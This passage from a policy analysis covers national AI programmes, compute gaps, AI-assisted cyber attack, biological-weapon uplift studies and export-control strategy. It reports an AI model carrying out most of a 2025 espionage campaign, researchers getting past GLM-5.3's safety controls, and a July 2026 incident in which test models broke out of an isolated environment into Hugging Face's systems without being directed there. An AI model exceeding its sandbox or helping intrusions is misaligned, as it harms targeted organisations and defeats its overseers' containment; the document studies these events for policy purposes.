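The table adds four more cases. Most of its figures come from Joshi, CNAS, and Woodward and Rogoyski. The figures for the largest chip orders come from Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026). The figures for the French company Mistral's latest model come from Nolan's *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* (2026), and those for its latest funding come from Mistral AI's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*.

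| State | Money | Chips in hand | Researchers | Leading models | Distance from the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | About $148 billion invested at home and abroad since 2024 | Over 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips in one government cloud; 5-gigawatt campus planned | Relies heavily on foreign expertise | Falcon, Jais, K2 Think | Far behind |
| Saudi Arabia | Over $100 billion planned for HUMAIN, the state's AI company | No reliable count; up to 600,000 Nvidia chips on order or planned in June 2026 | No reliable count | Arabic-language models | Far behind |
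| France and the EU | €3 billion raised by Mistral in 2026; EU programme aims for €200 billion | 13,800 at one Mistral site in June 2026; 24,000 in Germany's Jupiter supercomputer | Mistral's founders came from Google DeepMind and Meta | Mistral Large 4, October 2026 | Level with a leading Chinese open model on one coding test; 41 per cent against 60.9 for Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 |
| South Korea | Not disclosed for its main model | 1,024 to 1,536 H200s used to train that model | Strong universities and technology companies | A.X K1, December 2025 | Far behind |
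| India | $5.5 billion raised by 1,700 companies since 2024 | 38,000 in the national programme, early 2026 | Second-largest number of AI authors and inventors in Stanford's data | Sarvam | Far behind |
| Russia | No comparable figure | No comparable figure; US export controls apply | Strong scientific tradition, but many programmers left after 2022 | GigaChat, from the bank Sberbank | No comparable test |

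CNAS judged every national model trained from scratch up to June 2026 to be "far behind", but did not give the gap in months. The figures in the money column are also hard to compare because they mix government plans with private investment.

The UAE and Saudi Arabia have money without frontier models. South Korea looks more like a country with talent but too few chips. A.X K1, which a group led by the phone company SK Telecom trained, has 519 billion weights and uses 33 billion of them for each token. It learned from about 10 trillion tokens, so the usual rule gives:

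6 × 33 billion × 10 trillion ≈ 2.0 × 10²⁴ operations

Kimi K3 took an estimated 2.4 × 10²⁵, or 12 times as many. The Korean training run lasted about 73 days, so a run the size of K3's on the same chips would last:

12 × 73 ≈ 880 days

India's national programme has about 25 times as many chips as SK Telecom used at its peak, which is in principle enough for a serious attempt at a frontier model. But many companies and universities presumably share those chips, and the Indian government is paying for Sarvam rather than a frontier model. Sarvam covers the country's 22 national languages, and rural patients can use it to reach a doctor over WhatsApp.

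France is the most informative case, because it has the best model in the table without the most money or chips. Mistral trained Large 4, which has a trillion weights, on its own 10-megawatt cluster. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that 100,000 chips need 130 to 180 megawatts, so such a cluster might hold:

10 ÷ 180 × 100,000 ≈ 5,600 chips

10 ÷ 130 × 100,000 ≈ 7,700 chips

SpaceX's Colossus 2 has about 550,000, or 70 to 100 times as many. If the gap in training compute were that large, the formula for Chinese models would predict a lag of 21 or 22 months. Mistral seems to be much closer than that in coding.

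This comparison probably overstates Mistral's achievement. No American company uses a whole data centre of that size to train one model, so the real gap is smaller. Mistral also reported its own coding scores, after three weeks of extra training that raised its result on the test from 28 to 41 per cent. The independent tester Artificial Analysis found that an earlier version of Large 4 cost more than four times as much per task as open models of similar ability. *Avec son nouveau modèle, Mistral place la France au troisième rang mondial* (Saillofest, 2026) ranks France third in the world but describes the technology as less spectacular than the publicity. Even so, a European company with a small cluster has come closer to the frontier than states that plan to spend thirty times as much.

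### What American partners supply

Many national AI programmes depend on American companies. CNAS finds that more than three-fifths have a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those have an American one. Nvidia alone supplies 45 per cent of the infrastructure projects.

Such a partnership gives a state chips, data centres and people who know how to run them. It can also keep data inside the country and under its laws. It doesn't usually include the weights of the partner's best models or the methods for training them, and the state still needs the partner for spare parts and the next generation of chips. *Sovereign AI promises independence, but often deepens reliance on US vendors* (Chang, 2026) reports that Stanford researchers reached a similar conclusion about the offers from Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI. Governments get more control over where the technology is and which law applies, but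 not over the technology itself.

The UAE first tried to work with both American and Chinese companies. In 2023 the Biden administration tightened export restrictions on it because of its Chinese ties. The UAE then cut back many of those ties and adopted American security standards, and in return it got more reliable access to advanced chips and models. Joshi thinks that its investments in American companies also give it some influence in Washington.

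A supercomputer in a state's territory may therefore add little to what the state can build. In their *AI supply chain country report* (2026), Liu and Turobov distinguish between hosting an activity and being home to the company that runs it, and point out that neither alone puts the government in control. This matters for the world's chips as a whole. Epoch AI's estimates leave about 18 per cent of computing power outside the United States and China. Applied to the world's stock at the start of 2026, that is roughly:

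15 million × 0.18 = 2.7 million H100-equivalents

China's 10 per cent would be 1.5 million, compared with 2.7 million for all countries other than the United States and China. Together they would host more compute than China, yet only China has developers close to the frontier. One reason is that dozens of countries share the 2.7 million, and another is that American companies own or rent much of that compute. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

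### Whether money is still too short

Perhaps even the large sums in the table are too small. Abecassis and colleagues project the cost of the world's leading computing cluster at $3 billion in 2025, $5.7 billion in 2026, $10.8 billion in 2027 and $20.6 billion in 2028. A state that bought a cluster of that size every year would pay:

3 + 5.7 + 10.8 + 20.6 ≈ $40 billion

The UAE's reported investment would cover this cost more than three times over. However, much of that money went abroad, some of it to American companies, so the total is not the budget of an Emirati laboratory. A laboratory also has to pay for staff, experiments and electricity. Industrial electricity costs about twice as much in Europe as in the United States.

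A lack of money is a more convincing explanation for why Mistral has not built a frontier model. Its largest funding round yet, €3 billion in 2026, would not have paid for that year's leading computing cluster. Anthropic, by comparison, raised $65 billion in a single round in May.

Abecassis and colleagues argue that no middle-sized country could keep up alone without something like a war economy. That seems too strong for hardware alone, since the 2028 cluster would cost less than 0.7 per cent of France's yearly output. But their claim also covers continuous research, and a government without paying customers would have to find the money every year. They propose that such countries pool their resources, as Europeans did to build Airbus. The EU's plan for four or five "gigafactories" of about 100,000 chips each is a step in this direction, though together they would have at most 500,000 chips,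 slightly fewer than Colossus 2 alone.

### Whether the chips are late

The Gulf states may simply be waiting for their chips. Air Street Press tracks orders for one of Nvidia's recent product lines, Grace-Blackwell. By June 2026, customers had about 100,000 of these chips running, were installing 309,000 and had announced plans for 1.66 million:

100,000 ÷ (100,000 + 309,000 + 1,660,000) ≈ 5 per cent

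American customers are also waiting for chips, so the delays don't affect only national programmes. But they hurt followers badly because the world's capacity is growing so quickly. Epoch AI finds that chip sales grow about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, a delivery that arrives a year late makes up only 40 per cent as large a share of the world's new capacity as it would have if delivered on time.

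Planned data centres may never open. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* counts 5 gigawatts of announced capacity in the UAE, 5 in India, 4 in South Korea and 3.5 in Saudi Arabia, but warns that such large projects may be more likely to fail there than in the United States or Europe.

American policy caused some of the delay. The tighter chip export rules of 2023 also covered Saudi Arabia, as Lennart Heim, an expert on AI chips, explains in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*. The Gulf states had money but couldn't freely spend it on chips, so they are not yet a fair test of whether a state with both can build a frontier model. If late chips are the main obstacle, Emirati and Saudi models should improve sharply within a year or two of the new data centres opening.

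Late deliveries can't be the whole explanation, however. The UAE's government cloud already has more and newer chips than SK Telecom used for A.X K1, but the Emirati government set it up to run public services, not to train a rival to Claude.

Russia's experience is consistent with almost any of the explanations, so it reveals little about what talent can do without chips. American controls have cut off direct chip sales to Russia, but the country lost foreign investment and many of its programmers at about the same time, and it is paying for a war. Russian developers may also have rented chips abroad, as Chinese developers did.

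### Whether know-how is missing

Woodward and Rogoyski think keeping pace requires the accumulated know-how of the leading laboratories, which money alone doesn't buy. Mistral fits this view well. Its founders had learned their trade at two of the companies with that know-how, and they released their first model within months of starting Mistral in 2023.

Meta is a useful comparison because it has plenty of chips, data and money, and no government limits its access to them. Abecassis and colleagues suggest that it has struggled to reach the frontier partly because it lacks enough leading researchers. If they are right, know-how can be scarce even for a company in California, and a Gulf state with a new data centre would probably find it harder to acquire.

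One reason for more hope about middle-sized countries is that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. But this count includes people who left for California long ago, whom these countries might invite home, so it overstates the talent they already have. Many of these researchers would want a large computing cluster before they moved, and a government may hesitate to pay for one before it has the people. Each shortage can therefore prolong the other, which makes their effects hard to separate when comparing countries.

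Mistral supports the talent view more than any other case here, but it is only one company, and it also had American chips, European investors and a large body of published research to learn from. We can't know how well less experienced founders would have done with the same computing cluster.

### Choosing not to build

Some states may not have tried. Winter-Levy and his co-authors argue that the right strategy depends on how fast AI advances and on the "frontier premium", the gap between the best systems and cheap alternatives such as open models. When the premium is small, a state gains little by building. Woodward and Rogoyski put the cost of running open or licensed models for a government's sensitive work at tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. At $100 million, the leading cluster of 2026 would cost 57 times as much:

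$5.7 billion ÷ $100 million = 57

A state that paid to build a frontier model and succeeded would be some months ahead of the models anyone can download for free. Most finance ministries would refuse to fund the attempt, and CSET's advice that countries behind the frontier may do better to adopt AI quickly would support their decision.

Several allies of the United States made a similar choice about nuclear weapons. Japan, Germany and South Korea have the industry and scientists to build them but rely on American protection, so their lack of arsenals doesn't show that they lack the skill. In the same way, the absence of a Japanese frontier model is weak evidence that Japan couldn't build one. Woodward and Rogoyski describe Japan's programme as a selective fallback, and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) finds that Japan, Britain and Germany, once prominent in AI supercomputing, now have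 only a marginal share of it.

The comparison with nuclear weapons has limits. An ally's nuclear guarantee works without anyone using it, whereas companies and agencies use AI every day and notice at once when it stops, as they did in June 2026. The option to build also lasts longer for nuclear weapons, because an old design is still useful, while a team that stops training models falls behind within a year. A government that wants to keep the option to build frontier models must therefore keep paying for chips and researchers. Preserving that option may be one purpose of models like A.X K1, even if they never reach the frontier.

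Washington pressed its allies not to build nuclear weapons, but it encourages them to buy American chips. France built its own bomb partly because it doubted that the United States would honor its security guarantee and risk American cities to defend Paris. France now also has Mistral, the strongest AI developer outside the United States and China. The parallel may be a coincidence, since Mistral is a private company that sells to businesses worried about losing access to closed models.

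States were already building their own models before the June cut-off because they feared losing access. In February, CNAS (2026) described many national programmes as a hedge against Washington changing the rules. The number of national models trained from scratch has roughly doubled every year, which CNAS attributes to the same worry. But about two-thirds of these models have fewer than 70 billion parameters, so most of the governments behind them want a fallback rather than a model that matches Anthropic's.

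Hymans counted only states whose leaders had clearly decided to seek the bomb, so that he wouldn't mistake lack of interest for inability. Nobody seems to have made such a count for frontier models. South Korea might qualify, since its government wants the country to be one of the world's top three AI powers. Saudi Arabia might too, once HUMAIN has its chips. India, Japan and Switzerland probably wouldn't, because their programmes aim at local languages, public services or a fallback. By that standard, only two or three wealthy states outside the United States and China have tried and so far failed, and none of them has yet had money, chips and experienced people at the same time.

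## How much organization harmful use requires: cyber attack and biological weapons

According to the integration view, a downloaded model alone will do little for a state. That is plausible for an army, but some harmful uses, such as cyber attack and biological weapons, need far fewer people. Hackers working for a state have already used AI to break into real networks, but the public evidence on biological weapons comes from weapons programmes that ended long before current AI and from experiments with volunteers.

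### The 2025 espionage campaign

Most public information about the 2025 attack on roughly thirty organisations comes from Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), because the attackers used Anthropic's model, Claude. The targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

Claude did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, including mapping networks, finding flaws, writing code to exploit them, testing stolen passwords and sorting the stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. People chose the targets and approved the most important steps, such as breaking into a network and taking data out of it.

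This saved a lot of labour. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its work. At the longer of these times, an operator who did nothing else could keep up with:

240 minutes ÷ 10 minutes = 24 attacks at once

The real number was probably lower, because the operators also had to check Claude's results. These included passwords that didn't work and publicly available information presented as important discoveries. Anthropic considers such errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

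The 80 to 90 per cent figure also leaves out much of what the group contributed. Its programmers had built a system that connected Claude to ordinary hacking tools and kept track of each attack. After the break-ins, the group seems to have handed its access to other teams for longer-term operations. A state without such teams could have made the same break-ins but learned much less from them.

Anthropic argues that groups with less experience and fewer resources could now attack on this scale. The campaign is weak evidence for that, since Anthropic describes these attackers as well-resourced and professional. It is better evidence that an established hacking unit can start using AI without waiting for the rest of the government to change.

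### What a downloaded model can do

Anthropic could close the attackers' accounts, but nobody can cut off a state that runs an open-weight model on its own servers, so it matters how well such models can carry out attacks. CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested one such model, Kimi K3, in July 2026 and described the test in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

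On ExploitBench, the test based on flaws in Google's Chrome browser, the model has to write code, called an exploit, that uses each flaw to attack a computer. K3 scored 32 per cent, compared with 24 per cent for GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model at cyber attack. The attack on the simulated company network of about 20 machines had 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

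| Result | Kimi K3 | Best closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws that let the model run any code it chose | 0 of 41 | About 20 of 41 |
| Average progress through the simulated network | Step 17 of 32 | Step 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete attacks on the network | 1 in 10 | 6 or 7 in 10 |

Each attempt on the network could use up to 100 million tokens, which would cost at most $300 at Moonshot's price of $3 per million. At a rate of one success in ten attempts, each success would cost up to about $3,000. But ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely, and K3's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from below 1 per cent to about 45 per cent. The figures for average progress are better evidence that K3 was well behind.

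The simulation was also easier to attack than many real networks. The model started with access to the network, nobody was defending it, and setting off an alarm had no consequences. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a British government finding from March 2026 that attacks by current models tend to be fairly easy to detect. A state that wants to spy undetected for months would therefore still need people who know how to hide an intrusion.

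K3 was the best open-weight model at cyber attack for only a few weeks. In August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which it had trained to find flaws through practice. Z.ai considered the model so capable that it delayed publishing the weights by two weeks to strengthen the safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, still got past the controls in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated tests, using simple techniques. They did the work for Anthropic, which sells competing models, but a state with the weights could remove the controls anyway.

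### From security fix to attack

The most worrying result with GLM-5.3 comes from an experiment by Epoch AI. When programmers fix a flaw in open-source software, they often publish the corrected code before users receive the update. Attackers can study the correction to identify the flaw, then attack users who don't have the update yet.

Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tried this on the Firefox browser, which has about 200 million users. They gave GLM-5.3 only information that was public when each version came out. It produced a working attack on each of the six versions released between 17 September and 26 October 2026. A user only had to open a web page for the attacker to read files on their computer. GLM-5.3 had up to 48 hours for each version, and its fastest attempt took 12 hours.

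Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing. The researchers had first spent more than $100,000 on preliminary tests and on building a realistic environment for the model to work in. If an attacker had the same initial costs, the average cost would depend on how many attacks it made:

6 attacks: ($100,000 + 6 × $1,000) ÷ 6 ≈ $17,700 each

100 attacks: ($100,000 + 100 × $1,000) ÷ 100 = $2,000 each

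Any government could afford either, but a permanent unit would get much more for its money than a team that carries out a few attacks and disbands. Part of the $100,000 paid for research that an attacker could skip, so the figures for small numbers of attacks are probably too high.

This kind of work used to depend on scarce specialists who could reconstruct a flaw from its fix. Anthropic says frontier models have largely removed this bottleneck. Its Mythos Preview model built working exploits from 8 of 18 recent Firefox fixes. It also built 8 complete attacks from 21 fixes to the core of Windows, whose source code isn't public. GLM-5.3 is further evidence that a state can now get some of this skill by downloading a model, where it once had to hire specialists.

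However, Ament and colleagues spent about as much on Chrome and failed to break into it. Their attacks on the latest versions of Firefox also needed a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla, the browser's developer, fixed on 27 October after the researchers reported it. A state that relied on that flaw would have had to find another. An attack of this kind can lose its value within days, so the attacker needs people to keep looking for new flaws, or at least to run a model that does.

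Defenders can use the same abilities. Selected organisations with early access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by six to seven months in cyber capability, so defenders with access to the best models have about that long to find and fix flaws before anyone can download a similar model. The Firefox experiment is a reason to doubt that this is enough, because publishing a fix can help attackers unless users get the update almost immediately.

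### States with and without hacking units

A state with an established hacking unit already has targets, analysts and experience of hiding its attacks, but it often has too few skilled operators. AI relieves that shortage, so the unit can attack many more organisations with the same staff. Its operators can also get the model initial access to a network, which K3 was given in the test, and can tell when the model has made something up.

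A state without such a unit starts from almost nothing, so it has more to gain in relative terms. With a few programmers and a downloaded model, it could probably break into small, badly defended networks. Woodward and Rogoyski concluded in August 2026 that AI makes it easier to exploit existing weaknesses on a large scale but doesn't yet get attackers into systems with sound basic security. Epoch AI's later experiment weakens that conclusion, because even people who had installed every Firefox update were exposed.

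An accident in July 2026 also suggests that a break-in can require very little human direction. OpenAI was testing several of its most capable models, with reduced safeguards, in what it thought was an isolated environment. The models obtained login details, found a previously unknown flaw and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, the model library. Nobody at OpenAI chose Hugging Face as the target. But these were some of the strongest closed models, so a state with only open-weight models couldn't yet count on the same result.

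After breaking in, a state benefits from espionage only if it recognises the few documents that matter among thousands, connects them with what it already knows and gets them to someone who can act on them. AI can translate and sort the documents, as Claude did in 2025, but it can't ensure that a minister reads the summary. A government that only wants to disrupt a rival's hospitals or steal money can skip most of these steps. The integration view is mostly wrong about disruption and theft, since a small team with a good open-weight model might be enough.

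### Why state biological weapons programmes struggled

In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a scholar of weapons proliferation, disputes the idea that a small team could acquire biological weapons, even though the science is widely published and the equipment has ordinary uses. She interviewed former American and Soviet weapons scientists and studied the records of several other programmes. She concludes that developing these weapons is slow and expensive and rarely achieves what its sponsors expect, however much they spend.

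She explains that living organisms are sensitive to how people handle them and often behave unpredictably, so scientists need a lot of experience that they can't get from published papers. A programme therefore succeeds only if its staff can create this know-how and pass it on. This depends on management, stable teams and close contact between researchers and the people who produce the weapon.

Secrecy makes all of this harder. A state that wants to hide its programme usually divides the work between separate groups and tells each as little as possible. This protects the secret but keeps a group that has solved a problem from helping another that is stuck on it. The Soviet programme employed tens of thousands of people over several decades and still had trouble transferring work between sites. Iraq filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents before the 1991 Gulf War, but the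 weapons would probably have spread the agents poorly. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but its biological attacks in the early 1990s aren't known to have killed anyone.

These cases fit Hymans's account of badly managed nuclear projects, and they are weak evidence for the same reason. War and inspections ended Iraq's programme before it had much time to improve, and the United States gave up its own in 1969 by political choice. The Soviet programme eventually produced weapons despite bad management and extreme secrecy. So organizational problems can delay a determined state by years and cost it a great deal of money, but they don't reliably stop it.

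Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, object that the word "tacit" lumps together skills that differ greatly in difficulty. People can learn individual manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but learning to diagnose an undocumented failure takes years. Jia and colleagues argue that the simplest kinds of misuse require only the basic skills, so relying on inexperience for protection is risky.

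Jia and colleagues are partly discussing different goals from Ben Ouagrham-Gormley. An armed force wants a weapon it can store, deliver and rely on, and that won't infect its own troops. Someone who merely wants to cause an outbreak can do without most of that. The historical record is therefore more reassuring about states that want a dependable military weapon than about terrorists or a government desperate enough to accept an uncontrolled epidemic.

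### Whether AI helps people in the laboratory

If expertise is the main barrier, AI could lower it by answering questions that used to require an experienced colleague. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with 153 people who had very little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on harmless tasks that resemble steps in producing a virus.

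Very few in either group completed the three core tasks:

With AI: 4 ÷ 77 ≈ 5.2 per cent

Internet only: 5 ÷ 76 ≈ 6.6 per cent

The difference is a single person, so the trial provides no evidence that AI helped novices finish the whole sequence, but it can't rule this out. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of 40.4 per cent with AI and 18.8 per cent without. They calculate that, with so few successes, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

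Combining the results of all the tasks gave a more sensitive estimate. AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent range of 0.74 to 2.62, so it could slightly reduce a novice's chances or more than double them. The group with AI also got further through almost every stage of the work. Even so, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a hand movement is easier to copy from a video than from a description.

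A later study of the participants' conversations and notebooks makes the result less reassuring. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, looked at one task in which participants had to choose the right materials before starting the practical work. According to the original analysis, 56 people in the AI group had chosen correctly, and only 12 of them finished the task. But many had requested the right materials along with several wrong ones. Only 29 went on to use a combination and a method that could have worked:

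Original count: 12 ÷ 56 ≈ 21 per cent

Corrected count: 12 ÷ 29 ≈ 41 per cent

Many participants therefore failed before their manual skills mattered, and the models had often given them wrong advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, so a new trial might find a larger effect. But the 41 per cent may be too optimistic, because the people who chose correctly despite bad advice were perhaps also better at laboratory work. The others might have done worse even with the right materials.

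AI helps novices much more when the work is entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested 10 people without a scientific or technical background and 47 with one. Novices with AI were about 4.2 times as accurate as those without it, but less accurate than the models working alone, so they must sometimes have ignored good answers or asked poor questions. The tasks and participants differ too much for a strict comparison, but the gap between 4.2 and 1.4 suggests much of the benefit disappears in the laboratory.

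All participants in the laboratory trial also had a great advantage over a real weapons programme, because Hong and colleagues supplied a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, and nobody had to combine the separate tasks into one project or keep it secret. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters predicted that the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would double if a repeat of the trial found that AI made novices five times as successful. They evidently expect these other obstacles to prevent most of the extra laboratory success from resulting in an outbreak, though a doubling would still be very serious.

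Studies of novices are also a poor guide to what states could do, because states can employ trained biologists. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses* similarly argues that help for experts matters more and comes first. An expert can ask better questions and is more likely to notice a wrong answer. In Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview, biologists with doctorates wrote considerably better plans with the model than with only the internet, but evaluators judged none of the plans fully workable. Nobody seems to have published a trial of experts using AI in a laboratory, so we know least about how much AI helps experts with laboratory work, which is the effect most relevant to states.

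Even a large effect wouldn't remove the problems that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes. A model could give each isolated group in a secret programme some of the general expertise it lacks. But it couldn't give one group another's latest results unless someone entered them into a shared system, and a single spy or hacker might then be able to read everything.

### Ranking the uses

No study directly compares how much organization these uses require, so the order in this table is a judgement based on the evidence above and on how armed forces have adopted earlier technologies.

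| Use of AI | Who has to work differently | Organizational change required |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber attack by an existing hacking unit | The unit itself | Low |
| Cyber attack by a state without such a unit | A new team of programmers and analysts | Low to moderate |
| A biological weapon that an armed force could rely on | A secret network of laboratories and production sites, and the forces that would use the weapon | Moderate to high |
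| AI throughout the conventional forces | Most of the armed forces, including commanders | High |

We can be fairly confident that cyber attack belongs at the top, at least for espionage and theft, but less confident about its place in wartime. To make an enemy's air defences fail just as aircraft cross the border, hackers have to plan with the air force months ahead and keep their access until then. That is much closer to conventional military integration than to the 2025 campaign.

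Conventional use is a broad category, and some of it is easy. An intelligence office that uses a model to translate intercepted messages has to change less than a state that sets up its first hacking unit.

The ranking of biological weapons is the most uncertain. A state has to build a new organization for them, whereas using AI in its conventional forces means changing a very large existing one, and it isn't obvious which is harder. The ranking also depends on the aim, since a crude attack might require only a small team and could rank close to cyber attack. Repeating the laboratory trial with 2026 models and trained biologists would help to settle the ranking, but it wouldn't measure how well a government can run a secret programme for ten years.

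## What each answer implies for nonproliferation strategy

An established hacking unit can start using a downloaded model almost at once, while an army may need years to reorganize around one. So a government trying to keep a dangerous capability from spreading needs to decide which obstacle to strengthen and to know how long that obstacle will last.

### How long a control can last

Sytsma (2026) treats the spread of a dangerous capability as a problem of price in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, a framework published by RAND. Once a leading developer has demonstrated the capability, the cost of reproducing it falls as chips improve, methods become more efficient and knowledge spreads. Each actor weighs this cost against what the capability is worth to it, so as the cost falls, more actors want the capability than the authorities will tolerate. A control can therefore weaken under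 an unchanged policy, because the authorities have more actors to watch.

Sytsma concludes that a system of controls fails only if three conditions hold at once, and that policy can influence two of them. Judging by his argument, the conditions seem to be that costs keep falling, that too many actors come to want the capability, and that stopping them takes more effort than the authorities can sustain. Governments can do little about falling costs.

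Raising the cost changes the decision only for actors near the margin. A state that would pay almost any price will still pay, and one that found the old price too high needed no deterring. For those in between, a simple formula gives the delay:

time bought = time in which the cost halves × log₂(factor by which the control raises the cost)

If the cost halves every 8 months, a control that makes the capability four times as expensive buys:

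8 × log₂ 4 = 16 months

Suppose reproducing a capability costs $1 billion at first, the cost halves every eight months, and a state is willing to spend $125 million. Without the control, the state has to wait for three halvings, or 24 months. With the control, the cost starts at $4 billion and the state has to wait for five halvings, or 40 months.

The result depends heavily on how fast the cost of a given capability falls. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses estimates that better methods cut the compute needed about threefold a year, and that each dollar buys 1.3 times as much compute every year. Together, these make the capability 3.9 times cheaper each year. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates of threefold to 60-fold a year for better methods alone.

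| Yearly fall in cost | Time bought if a control doubles the cost | If it quadruples the cost | If it raises the cost tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 8 months | 15 months | 25 months |
| 3.9-fold | 6 months | 12 months | 20 months |
| 60-fold | 2 months | 4 months | 7 months |

The 16 months in the example are therefore near the top of the range. But small developers may progress more slowly than the average rate. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that most efficiency gains so far have favoured large training runs. In an extreme case, a new method helps only developers with enough compute to use it, and a state with a small cluster would wait longer than the formula predicts. A lasting shortage of compute might push researchers to look for methods that suit small runs, so a strict control could gradually make itself less effective.

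The formula also assumes that the state trains its own model. A control can't delay the state past the point when it can get an equally capable model another way. If a company publishes the weights of such a model 8 months after the capability first appears, the state in the example can download them then instead of waiting 24 or 40 months.

Sytsma recommends forms of enforcement whose cost grows slowly as the number of actors rises. To see why, suppose that the number of actors doubles each time the cost halves, and that the authorities can sustain 16 times their initial effort. They would reach their limit after:

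Effort grows in proportion to the number of actors: 4 doublings × 8 = 32 months

Effort grows with its square root: 8 doublings × 8 = 64 months

These assumptions are illustrative, but the difference is large. Inspecting every buyer of AI chips is the first kind of enforcement, while watching the few factories that make them is closer to the second.

### Chip controls

If compute is the limit, governments should control chips, the machines that make them and access to rented computing power. These controls mainly stop states from training a large model or serving one to many users.

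*Recursive Self-Denial*, by the research firm Rhodium Group, estimates how different American policies would change the compute gap with China. It compares the computing power installed in the United States with everything available to Chinese companies, including what they rent. In one scenario, Washington lets Chinese companies rent American compute through large American cloud providers. In the other, it strictly enforces limits on rental and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences, which would double the 2027 gap from sixfold to twelvefold. The last column below applies the formula used earlier for Chinese models, assuming compute grows 4.2-fold a year on both sides.

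| American policy | Chinese chip production | Compute gap in 2030 | Predicted lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive | Grows well | 3 times | 5 months |
| Permissive | Disappoints | 5 times | 8 months |
| Strict | Grows well | 5 times | 8 months |
| Strict | Disappoints | 17 times | 14 months |

If strict enforcement has no effect on Chinese chip production, it adds three to six months to the lag by 2030. The main objection is that it increases that production. If strict controls made Chinese chipmakers succeed where they would otherwise have fallen short, the gap would be fivefold under either policy, and the controls would have gained nothing by 2030.

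Beijing's reluctance to import H200s is evidence against this objection. An article in Lawfare also attributes that reluctance to a wish to steer demand to Chinese chips. If Beijing will support its chipmakers whatever Washington sells, controls on chipmaking equipment matter a great deal, because they affect whether that support succeeds.

Chip controls fail through smuggling, foreign production and more efficient training. Barnett thinks that governments can track newly made chips much more easily than chips already sold, and that a wide spread of hidden chips would be hard to reverse. States that expect a ban may stockpile chips beforehand. Enforcement can also be slow. According to Rhodium Group, the Commerce Department delayed for months before restricting Megaspeed, the Singapore company under investigation for supplying Chinese customers, in late November 2026.

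A shrinking compute gap would be the clearest sign of failure, and a strong model trained across many small sites would be another. The November 2026 rule allows Chinese companies to rent a few hundred chips at a time, which is harmless only as long as they can't combine distant clusters efficiently. Barnett suggests limiting the total memory of unmonitored clusters, or asking internet providers to look for unusual data transfers, though a competent state might disguise them.

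### Security standards and release rules

If model weights are the limit, policymakers can slow the spread by making weights harder to steal and by influencing what developers publish. Both measures mainly work against states that can't train a similar model themselves.

Companies have a commercial reason to underinvest in security, so the first instrument probably requires a government to set and check standards. RAND studied how other risky industries, including nuclear power, chemicals and health care, get companies to follow security rules. It found that they need capable institutions, clear security requirements, a way to verify compliance, and enforcement. AI developers have detailed proposals for the security requirements. The other three are harder, because a government that wants to inspect a developer's security needs staff who understand it.

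Release rules have to work before publication, because a developer can't recall published weights. Khawam (2026) therefore argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls are useful only at the right chokepoints. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) finds no commonly adopted standard for when to publish an advanced model, and proposes tiers that let a developer release more as it provides more evidence of safety. A state could then download models that had passed safety tests, but not the most dangerous models.

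Such a rule would do little without China's participation, because Chinese companies publish the best open-weight models. Beijing could build on its existing reviews of public AI services, which must pass a security assessment before launch. More than 700 models had completed the required filing by the end of 2025. These reviews cover services and their content. To extend them to the release of weights, Beijing would still have to decide that publishing weights could threaten China's security.

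A single theft or release can defeat controls on weights in a day. Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*, observes that controls on software and data have historically done far worse than controls on physical goods. The failure may also be irreversible. Barnett notes that even a government that honestly deleted a dangerous model could not prove to its rivals that no copy remained.

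One sign that a control has failed is an open model that matches a restricted one. Francis (2026) reports that Kimi K3 performed about as well as Fable on benchmarks, soon after Washington lifted its restrictions on Fable. But K3 was much weaker at cyberattacks, so the comparison has to measure the capability that the control is meant to contain.

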